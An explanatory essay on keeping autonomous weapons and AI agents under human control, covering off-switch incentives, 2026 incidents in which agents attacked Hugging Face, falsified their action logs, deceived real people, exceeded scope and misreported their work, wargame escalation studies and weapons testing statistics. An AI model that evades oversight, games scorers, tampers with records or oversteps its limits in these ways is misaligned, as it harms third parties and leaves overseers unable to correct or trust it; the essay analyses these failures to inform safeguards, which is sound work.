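Most safeguards in a human-controlled system depend on someone being able to interrupt it, but an interruption also lowers the system's score. Suppose a drone gets 1,000 points for destroying its target and none if its operator recalls it, and that it always succeeds unless recalled. If the operator recalls one flight in five, the drone averages 800 points with a working radio and 1,000 without one. A 100-point penalty for losing the radio still leaves it with 900, so cutting the link remains the better plan. Keeping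 the link scores higher only if the penalty exceeds 200 points.

If the operator recalled half the flights, the penalty would have to exceed 500. The software therefore gains most from avoiding supervision when people have the most reason to intervene.

A system does not need an instinct for survival to resist being switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if somebody switches it off. For almost any goal, staying switched on and keeping access to equipment make success more likely. Accurate reporting can also become an obstacle to the goal, because an officer who reads that a plan endangers a village may cancel it.

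Designers could give the drone points for obeying a recall, but the right number is hard to set. If obeying earned the same 1,000 points as a successful attack, and attacks succeeded only 90% of the time, the drone would score more on average by being recalled than by attacking. It could then raise its expected score by flying towards friendly troops until its operator called it back. Awarding 900 points would remove the incentives to avoid a recall and to provoke one, but only while the 90% estimate was right.

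Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues proposed a different approach in a 2016 paper called *The Off-Switch Game*. They made the machine uncertain about what its operator values, so that an order to stop gives it useful information. Suppose a target has a 90% chance of being military and a 10% chance of being civilian. Hitting a military target earns 100 points, and hitting a civilian one loses 500. Attacking at once earns an average of 40 points (90 − 50). If the operator can stop every wrong attack, the average rises to 90, so the software does better by leaving the operator in control.

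The advantage disappears if the software is certain it is right, or if the operator is usually wrong. The Air Force's experimental missile finder showed that overconfidence is a danger. A separate recall path is a stronger protection because it does not depend on the targeting software's calculations.

### Colonel Hamilton's drone

The events in the best-known illustration of this problem never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. He described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites but needed a human operator's final permission for each attack. When the operator refused permission, the drone could not earn the points, so it killed the operator. After its trainers began deducting points for killing the operator, it destroyed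 the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

The society's published summary presented this as a simulation the Air Force had run, and news organisations around the world repeated it. The Air Force denied running one. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to realise the outcome was plausible.

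The story is therefore no evidence of how often drones would behave this way, but it does show how a penalty for one method can leave another open. It also relies on poor design choices, since the imaginary drone earned points for unapproved attacks and could target its own operator. If it had earned points only for approved attacks, it would have gained nothing by killing the operator. It would still have gained by obtaining more approvals, perhaps by showing the operator only the evidence in favour of an attack.

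### Agents that exceeded their limits in 2026

Language-model agents now provide evidence from actual systems, although none of it comes from a weapon.

#### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to obtain hidden data by exploiting a particular weakness in one program. The instructions made clear that the agent should use only that weakness and would fail if it used another method. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety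 group.

The agents were mainly trying to learn how their work would be scored. They had already found a way to produce the hidden data for any task, but they assumed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject answers obtained the wrong way. They broke into another company's systems to get past this scorer, although OpenAI did not use one.

A learned tendency explains this better than unclear instructions do, because the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. OpenAI found that the main model involved, an internal research prototype, had probed its surroundings beyond its limits more and more often during part of its training and was sometimes rewarded for it. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp, but its tools had no setting for the time. It took control of the computer and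 changed the time there, and the training process rewarded the result.

This may not be the whole cause. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate with other agents, and an agent that found the message board received requests it might have treated as instructions. Wijk and colleagues saw some agents risk failing their own tasks to help the group, which simple pursuit of their own scores does not explain. The researchers' agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. They also had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse the records.

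Impossible tasks made the problem much worse. OpenAI reported that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents that could work for longer were also more likely to take part.

Orders in war are often impossible to carry out within the rules. An agent told to destroy a missile launcher by nightfall may find that the crew has parked it under a hospital. If the agent is rewarded only for destroying the launcher, it gains nothing by reporting the problem and has until nightfall to find a way around the rule against attacking hospitals. Designers should reward the agent for reporting that an order cannot be carried out within the limits, and end its working time when it does.

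The agents also experimented with altering the records of their own actions. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues examined showed clear interest in doing so, and about 7% of the records contained false entries. These entries were small trials, and the reasoning the researchers saw was about deceiving the automated scorer, not people. Anyone investigating why a drone hit a school would depend on the same kind of record, so a military force should keep that record where the agent cannot write to it.

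OpenAI detected the suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the main attack had ended, so an order to stop could no longer protect Hugging Face.

#### What happened when the rule was clearer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident later that month. It ran a cyber exercise 122 times with open internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

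A gap in the rules contributed. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of bounds, but did not say how the agents could use the internet. AISI also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within its limits, but agents also exceeded their limits in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI could not establish when the agents recognised that they were dealing with real people.

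AISI later measured how often models completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting harmful code in software that other people will install, in a simulation that touched no live systems. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI then clarified the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

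Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking for permission helps only if the request can be refused. A military agent should treat a message as permission only if it comes from an authorised officer and names the target and the action, so that an automatic acknowledgement from headquarters does not start an attack.

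The main weakness of the simulation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a test. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Still, AISI concluded from the transcripts and earlier incidents that the model might try the same thing outside a simulation.

In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI claims the opposite trend, describing the model as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, by OpenAI's figures, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both findings may be correct, because a model can keep to its limits in one kind of task and break them in another, and a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it begins. The conflict is a good reason not to accept one scope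 test, from a developer or anyone else, as proof that a model will stay within its limits on a different mission.

#### The model that OpenAI withheld

OpenAI also found problems with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and confirmed on 28 September that it would not release it, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe and misreported what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

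GPT-6.1 was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Armed forces face the same trade-off, because an agent that gives up at the first obstacle is of little use for defending a network under attack, but a more persistent agent will spend longer looking for a way past its limits.

Mint also describes an incident on 20 September, when a different model reached a public chatbot from a training run that was supposed to have no internet access. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. That delay may be tolerable in a laboratory, but an armed drone could finish its mission in less time.

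In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The company had resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the commentator thezvi, the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. A military agent with this tendency might not tell its commander that it never found out who was in a building.

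### Necessity as an excuse

Human commanders have long argued that victory justifies breaking the rules. In the late nineteenth century, the jurist Carl Lueder and others in Germany defended the doctrine of *Kriegsraison*, under which military necessity overrides the laws of war. A commander could set a rule aside if obeying it would prevent success or expose the army to extreme danger. The doctrine treated the laws as penalties that a large enough gain could outweigh.

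American military tribunals at Nuremberg rejected this argument after the Second World War. In the Hostages case of 1948, against German generals whose troops had killed hostages and other civilians in the Balkans, the judges held that military necessity does "not justify a violation of positive rules" and that an army must obey the law "even if it results in the loss of a battle or even a war". Later that year, the tribunal in the Krupp case reasoned that if each side could disregard the rules whenever it considered its own position critical, the laws of war would cease to exist, because they were made for exactly such situations.

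The same reasoning applies to software in which the value assigned to winning can rise. Headquarters will call a battle vital when it is losing, which is also when civilians most need the limit to hold. A rule against attacking civilians should therefore be a hard constraint that no estimate of the battle's importance can change.

Some rules do make exceptions for necessity. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid destroying enemy property unless the necessities of war imperatively demand it. In 1944, General Lothar Rendulic, later a defendant in the Hostages case, burned much of northern Norway while retreating because he expected Soviet troops to follow. They did not pursue him as he had feared. The tribunal convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him on that charge because he could honestly have judged the destruction necessary from the information he had.

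Whoever codes such rules must record which ones contain an exception for necessity and who may invoke it. If software learned from cases about burned houses that necessity excuses destruction, and then applied that lesson to the people inside, it would be following the doctrine that the tribunals rejected. Commanders also have a personal reason to obey, since they may have to answer to a court, while software has only the limits and penalties that people have given it.

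### How much of this applies to real weapons

Most weapons now in service do not plan. A Patriot battery or a Harpy drone follows a fairly fixed sequence and could not devise a scheme to silence its operator. It has few possible behaviours, so designers can test them to look for mistakes in its rules. Such a weapon can still be dangerous, as the Patriot's overly broad criteria showed in 2003, but the danger comes from the rules people wrote, not from the weapon searching for a way around them.

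The danger grows with the number of actions a system can take and how far ahead it plans, so planning software and cyber agents are a more urgent concern than missiles. A planner that only advises people can still do harm, for example by ranking plan B first and leaving out plan A. Army Cyber Command's agents, which Directive 3000.09 does not cover, are even more like the systems in these tests because they do similar work with computer networks.

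A second objection is that test agents differ from fielded systems. OpenAI and AISI switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later found that the instructions and surrounding software of its ordinary ChatGPT product could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

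The hundredfold reduction is a large improvement, although the developer measured it itself, on one kind of test. Its value depends on the scale of use. If an agent exceeded its limits in one task out of ten without these safeguards, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in 1,000, and a force that ran 1,000 tasks a day would still expect one breach a day. A military customer may also be unable to keep every safeguard. A filter that blocks all cyberattacks would prevent an offensive cyber unit's agent from doing its job, so the unit would need one that permits attacks on some networks and blocks attacks on others. The safeguards might not achieve the same reduction with that filter.

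Better models may also understand intent better, which would prevent some of the failures described here. A simple optimiser has no information about why a rule mentions "known civilians", but a modern language model can explain that the rule exists to protect people and that avoiding evidence of civilians would defeat its purpose. It could point out the gap in the rule before a mission and ask the commander to close it. Astra's requests for permission, which older models never made, are a modest sign of progress.

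But a model can understand a limit and still break it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face identified their actions as out of scope and continued, and Astra sometimes treated a reply as approval after recognising that it was probably automatic. A model that understands rules well can also find their loopholes more easily. Better understanding should reduce honest misreadings, but it protects less when training has rewarded success by any available means. A cyber agent should therefore have no credentials or network connection that would let it reach systems outside its orders, even if it can explain why they are out of bounds.

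## How language models behave in simulated wars

The agents that exceeded their limits in 2026 were working on computer networks. Researchers study how language models would behave in a war by using wargames, in which players make a government's or a commander's decisions in an invented conflict. People building safeguards mainly need to know whether a model follows the law when it plans an attack, and whether it remains restrained when it might lose.

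### Early experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Two 2024 studies set the pattern for this research. Developers have since replaced the tested models several times, so the studies' figures are now mainly of historical interest.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations with eight invented nations, named after colours and given partly conflicting goals. In each game, a single language model played all eight nations. Games lasted 14 turns, and on each turn a nation could send messages and choose up to three other actions from a list that ran from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios: a neutral start, a recent invasion and a recent cyberattack. They ran each combination ten times, for 150 games in total.

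The researchers scored every action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear action. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the game in any scenario. GPT-3.5 changed most. Its average score in the neutral scenario, which began with no attacks, rose from 10.15 to 26.02. In some games the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern that would have let them predict these jumps.

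GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose a nuclear action. Nuclear actions made up 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions in the neutral scenario. Because eight nations take hundreds of actions over 14 turns, that averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per game.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compares language models with 214 national security experts in a wargame. The experts formed 48 teams, each advising an American president during a crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, each team recommended rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, each team planned a response after the weapon misfired and caused casualties among Chinese maritime militia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game, with one model simulating a whole team. Each model played 80 games in each version of the experiment.

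GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for ten actions and GPT-4o for nine. All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon target automatically.

In the simulation, the president's orders listed three priorities: protect the lives of American service members, then limit damage to the carrier group, then avoid escalating the crisis. When the researchers added this list to the briefing, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels and to use the AI weapon in fully automatic mode. GPT-4 and GPT-4o became less likely to choose to hold fire unless fired upon. The researchers added all three priorities together, so the experiment can't show which one caused the changes. But it does show that an order to avoid escalation may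 fail to restrain a model when it ranks below an order to protect the model's own side.

Giving the model a cautious character did not help either. Lamparth and colleagues ran one set of games with every simulated player described as a strict pacifist and another with every player described as an aggressive sociopath, and found no significant difference in what the teams did.

Newer models still escalate, but researchers have mostly tested them in different games from older models, so the results do not show whether models in general now escalate less. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 72B recommended escalation significantly more than the other models it tested. It also found that models often gave less forceful advice to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Two governments on opposite sides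 of a crisis could therefore consult the same model and get different advice for reasons unrelated to the crisis.

### Nuclear crises between newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose what they would actually do. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Payne gave each option a number, from −95 to 1,000, which the models did not see.

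Payne counted "tactical nuclear use" in 95% of the games. The only exception was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, which lasted 40 turns and never went beyond an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

Payne counts every choice numbered 450 or higher as nuclear "use". Option 450 is a nuclear strike on a military target, and 575 and 725 are larger attacks. But 850 is a threat to destroy major cities unless the enemy surrenders, and 950 is a final warning. A leader who jumped straight to either would count as having used a nuclear weapon without firing one. The 95% is therefore the share of games that reached 450 or higher, and the share in which a weapon exploded could be lower.

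Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest option they chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of all choices. Opponents reduced their level of force only 25% of the time after a nuclear threat or strike.

#### How deadlines changed their conduct

Nine games had no deadline except the 40-turn limit. In the other twelve, the models were told that the game would end after 12 to 20 turns and that whoever held more territory would win. The table's win counts exclude each model's game against itself, but its nuclear figures include it.

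| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached 450 or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | Once, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | Twice, by accident |

GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. Without one, the median of its highest choice in each game was 175, which means moving nuclear weapons forward. With one, the median was 900. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, and its opponent, Gemini, came to expect that restraint to continue. On turn 19 of 20, GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes, which it described as strictly limited to military targets. The game included random accidents that could escalate a nuclear choice, and one turned these strikes into all-out war. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war itself,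 as is clear from the paper's main text, although several footnotes report that it did.

Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. On this account, the training set a high threshold for escalation rather than forbidding it, and the prospect of certain defeat could push the model past that threshold. Payne acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. Whatever the cause, someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have judged it far safer than it was.

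The deadline may not fully explain the results, because the games that had one also had more alarming instructions. In one scenario, the models were told that an enemy nuclear attack was imminent and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, they were told that defeat meant the destruction of their regime and that "all options must be considered". A model that then chose nuclear weapons was partly following suggestions in its briefing. Payne concedes that the design can't fully separate the deadline from the rest of the scenario. The best evidence that time pressure matters comes from a contest over mineral deposits, in which nobody's survival was at stake. GPT-5.2 still reached between 450 and 725 in both of its games there, but the winner took all the minerals, so the all-or-nothing prize could have been the cause.

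### One decision at a time

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, with no opponent and no scoring. It uses 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. In each, the model recommends one course of action to a named country. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every version of each scenario five times, with the options shuffled each time, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

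In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE (made by China's Baidu) to 23% for GLM (made by another Chinese developer). Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended a strike most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation.

These figures look far lower than Payne's, but the two studies count different things. A game in Payne's tournament contained about 31 choices on average. If each choice had carried an independent 1.9% chance of a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one strike in a game would have been:

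1 − 0.981³¹ ≈ 45%

At 10% per choice, it would have been 96%. Choices in a crisis are not independent, since one strike tends to provoke another, but the calculation shows why a low failure rate per decision is a poor guide to the risk over a long campaign.

Jensen and colleagues also tested pressure directly by adding two sentences to some escalation scenarios. The first said that the situation endangered the state's survival, and the second mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. The additions raised the rate of nuclear choices for only three of the eight models. The study can't show which sentence caused the increase, because the two always appeared together. Still, it provides better evidence than the deadline games that the stakes can change a model's advice, since the rest of the scenario stayed the same.

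The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. A commander who asked the same question again would often have received different advice.

### Tests of the law of war

Models usually refuse openly unlawful requests. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) gave eight models 322 prompts written to elicit help with violating international humanitarian law, such as advice on attacking civilians or using banned weapons. According to Hernandez Delgado, most models refused more than 90% of the prompts, and the best, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, refused over 98%. Some models gave only a curt refusal, while others cited the rule the request would break.

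An officer is more likely to ask a model for a plan to destroy an ammunition store by nightfall than to ask it to kill civilians. The model then has to notice that a clinic next door could make the attack unlawful. *WARBENCH* (2026) tests this kind of judgement with 136 military scenarios and scores how well models' decisions comply with the law. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 92.0%. Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on equipment in the field, scored 31.0%.

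Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of the violations. Another 27% involved attacks on protected sites, 19% indiscriminate attacks on civilians and 11% restricted weapons. The strongest models mostly avoided the obvious offences but sometimes misjudged proportionality when they had several competing objectives. Blycha and colleagues would leave judgements about proportionality to a commander and a legal officer, and these results support their position.

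*WARBENCH* also found no connection between how often a model refused military requests and how lawfully it behaved when it accepted them. Claude Opus 4.6 refused only 8.1% of requests. A buyer who chose a model for its high refusal rate could therefore end up with one that refuses lawful requests and still plans unlawful attacks. Even with the best-scoring model, a force that attacked 1,000 targets in a day would carry out 80 unlawful attacks if 8% of the plans broke the law and nobody caught them.

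A model could choose only lawful targets and still accept far more civilian deaths than its commander would, and a single compliance score would not show the difference. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) assesses the legality of a model's targets separately from the amount of civilian harm the model will accept, which it measures against the casualty thresholds in American practice.

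Published tests of whether models follow rules of engagement are harder to find. A model can learn the law of war from public texts, but it can learn the rules of engagement only from its orders. A direct test would order the model to spare a bridge it could lawfully attack, then repeat the order with a warning that the battle will be lost unless the bridge is destroyed.

### What a game can show

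One objection to all these experiments is that the models may treat them as fiction. A model may escalate more freely than it would in a war if it has learned that nobody dies in a game, or behave better if it suspects it is in a safety test. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the actions would have real consequences, but naming the nations Red and Purple made this less convincing. Lamparth's team instead stressed to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the players were only role-playing, and the results did not change significantly. This suggests that describing a simulation as role-play makes little difference, though the models might have taken it for fiction either way.

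A second problem is that a game's designers can build the result into its rules. In Payne's game, the side that chose the more forceful option gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that held back against an aggressive opponent therefore lost territory almost automatically. Payne treats the success of the more aggressive models as support for the theory that willingness to escalate brings an advantage, but much of that theory was already built into the scoring. The scoring also makes the models' lack of concessions less surprising. A fairer test would include a compromise that left both sides better off than fighting.

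The assigned roles also matter. Payne calls Gemini "the madman" because it was erratic and boasted of being unpredictable. However, the briefing for one of the two leaders described him as unpredictable, with an "intuitive with bravado" style, and Gemini repeated that phrase in its reasoning. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and behaved in its own characteristic way as either, and that different models behaved very differently when given the same briefings. This is good evidence that the briefings don't explain everything, but it doesn't show how the models would have behaved if both leaders had been cautious.

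Rivera and colleagues reply more broadly that armed forces would also give their models goals and a history of past conflicts. A real briefing may be as slanted as an invented one, so a model's sensitivity to its briefing is itself a danger.

People also escalate in games. In the Taiwan game, 94% of the human teams that acted aggressively in the first move did so again in the second. Of the teams that first tried to calm the crisis, 65% went on to act aggressively. GPT-4's figures were similar, at 99% and 73%. Rivera and colleagues, by contrast, say that people in similar games tend to be more cautious than their models were. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) points out that systematic comparisons between models and people in realistic crisis simulations remain scarce, so there is too little evidence to settle the matter. Payne's tournament had no human players. He contrasts the models' conduct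 with the absence of nuclear war since 1945, but warns that the record is short and that leaders may never have faced enough pressure.

For these reasons, none of the percentages can forecast what a model would do in a real war. Payne also stresses that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The games are more reliable when they compare the same model in two versions of one situation, as Jensen's team did. They can also disprove a claim of safety, such as a developer's claim that GPT-5.2 always avoids escalation, because a single game in which it escalated would be a counterexample, however artificial the rules.

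### What reduced escalation

Training had the largest measured effect. Rivera's team tested GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. In the neutral scenario, nuclear actions made up 7.08% of its choices and other violent actions 5.65%. Both figures were zero for the ordinary GPT-4. GPT-4-Base's stated reason for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." The comparison is imperfect because the base model was also worse at following the game's instructions and received a shorter history of earlier turns. The researchers warn that users can undo instruction and safety training fairly easily.

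Instructions can also reduce escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) tested two simple changes that users with little expertise could make, in a 14-day game with 27 possible actions. It reports promising early results with a small model that had received no safety training. The study did not measure whether the nations still achieved their objectives, so a model that did nothing for 14 days would have scored well for restraint despite being useless to a commander.

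Other changes reduced aggression without any instruction to show restraint. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Touchent, who found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. In the Taiwan game, the models were less aggressive when they answered directly than when they first simulated a discussion among advisers. The discussion raised the aggression of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to a level closer to that of the human teams.

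Effects like these are too erratic to rely on without checking. An instruction that makes one model less aggressive may do nothing to another, and a single restrained answer may be due to chance. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating each question, shuffling the options and changing the country that receives the advice. A force that wants to use an instruction as a safeguard would need to run these checks on its own model and scenarios, and repeat them whenever the developer updates the model.

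## Testing and approving the system

After checking a model or a weapon in this way, an armed force still has to decide whether to field it. Lawyers review the weapon, engineers and then troops test it, and senior officials approve or reject it. Once it is in service, somebody should monitor it, and it should be reviewed again if it changes significantly.

### From legal review to field use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of new weapons since 1974, three years before the Protocol existed. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, Directive 3000.09 calls for a preliminary legal review before formal development and another before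 fielding.

The lawyers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can aim it at a particular military target and limit its effects. They consider the weapon's normal, expected use, because soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. Article 36 sets no procedure and does not require states to publish the results, so outsiders seldom learn why a weapon passed.

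Lawyers can review a rifle largely from its design. For the imaginary radar-hunting drone, they also need to know how often it attacks the wrong transmitter, which only tests can show. A lawyer who approves the drone before those tests is relying on what its designers intended it to do.

Engineers first run developmental tests, which check each requirement under controlled conditions, for example by placing transmitters on both sides of the drone's boundary. In operational tests, ordinary troops then use the weapon in realistic conditions, preferably at night, with poor communications and an opposing team trying to fool it. A tired corporal may launch the drone after ten seconds instead of waiting the 40 that an engineer knows it needs to fix its position.

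Congress created the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing in 1983. Its director reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary, so a programme cannot easily hide a bad result. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff by roughly half. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that the GAO identified gaps in the Pentagon's testing policies that December and made 13 recommendations. The auditors wanted better testing partly so that troops would get new weapons sooner.

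### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the drone completes 300 independent trials without an unintended engagement. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At a rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%, so testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Over 10,000 uses, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 100 unintended engagements.

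The general formula for the highest rate consistent with n clean trials at 95% confidence is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

| Clean trials | Failure rate is below | Unintended engagements in 10,000 uses could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. At 20 flights a day, that would take more than four years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 trials.

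The true rate may be much lower than the limit in the table, or even zero. But a bad weapon can also pass by chance. A drone that attacks the wrong thing on average once in 200 flights has a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a mistake. If ten companies each offered a drone that bad, about two would pass.

The calculation is also valid only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. If testers fly ten missions at each of 30 sites, and the drone always behaves the same way at the same site, they learn little more than they would from 30 trials. An average can also hide a dangerous condition. If only ten of the 300 flights took place near a friendly radar, and none of them failed, the testers can conclude only that the failure rate there is below 26%.

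Testers also have to specify whether the error rate is per detection or per flight, because a rate that looks safe per detection can be much higher per flight. If a drone has a 1-in-10,000 chance of attacking each harmless transmitter it detects, and it detects 50 of them on every flight, it will attack one on about one flight in 200. The Patriot batteries of 2003 had the same problem on a larger scale because they observed friendly aircraft so many times.

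Testing safeguards separately can reduce the number of trials. Suppose the drone can attack a friendly radar only if its target recognition and its runtime monitor both fail. If each completes 300 trials without failing, each probably fails less than 1% of the time, and both would fail together less than once in 10,000 times. This replaces 30,000 trials with 600, though confidence in the combined figure drops to about 90%. The method works only if the two safeguards fail independently. If both use the same satellite navigation, one jammer could disable them together, so testers need to attack whatever the safeguards share.

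Field use eventually provides far more data than any test range. If the drone really fails less than once in 10,000 uses, the chance of two or more failures in its first 1,000 uses is below 0.5%, so two failures that early would be a good reason to suspend it. But someone has to discover the failures. A drone that destroys a civilian transmitter may report a successful attack on a radar, and the mistake will enter the monitoring data as a success unless analysts assess the damage independently.

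### What simulation adds

A simulator can run a million flights of the drone in the time a test range needs for a few dozen. Testers can combine rare events, such as a navigation failure during a dive towards a radar that has just gone silent. They can also try situations too dangerous to stage with people nearby, and repeat every test after each software change.

A million simulated flights without a failure show that a drone rarely fails in the simulator. More flights would reduce the statistical uncertainty but would not correct errors in the simulation. If the programmers left out how metal roofs reflect radar signals, for example, no number of simulated flights will reveal the omission.

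Simulation is therefore most useful for choosing which real trials to fly. Testers can search a million simulated flights for the 50 in which the drone came closest to attacking the wrong target, then recreate those 50 on the range. If the real drone turns 100 metres later than the simulated one, testers need to correct the simulator before relying on its other results. If the two match, that is evidence that the simulator is accurate in similar conditions, but it is weaker evidence for a city if all the real flights took place over desert.

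### Where the inference from test to battle breaks down

#### An enemy who adapts

Test statistics are calculated as if failures happen by chance, but an enemy will look for ways to cause them. Suppose a drone misreads only one signal pattern in 10,000 as a military radar. A test with 300 randomly chosen patterns would miss the fault 97% of the time. An enemy who discovers the pattern can broadcast it from a hospital roof, and the drone may then mistake the hospital for a radar site on nearly every flight.

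Programmes can prepare for enemy attempts to trick a weapon by hiring a team to try to break it and giving the team the knowledge an enemy might gain from a captured drone. If the team finds no weakness, the result is stronger evidence when the team had ample time and access, such as six months with a working copy. Even then, the result doesn't show how often the weapon would fail against a new trick.

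#### Software that changes after the review

Test results apply to the version tested. The AI-flown X-62A, for example, made 21 test flights, but DARPA said the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software along the way. The flights were a reasonable way to develop the software, but they don't count as 21 trials of one program.

A small correction to a separate component need not invalidate earlier tests of the rest of the system. If engineers change the colour of the operator's map, the tests of the fuse should still hold. Retraining a neural network is different, because new training data can alter its response to objects unrelated to the correction. A network retrained to recognise a new enemy radar might start to misidentify a civilian one. Testers therefore have to collect its failure statistics again from scratch, though they can quickly replay old recordings through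 the new version to catch obvious regressions.

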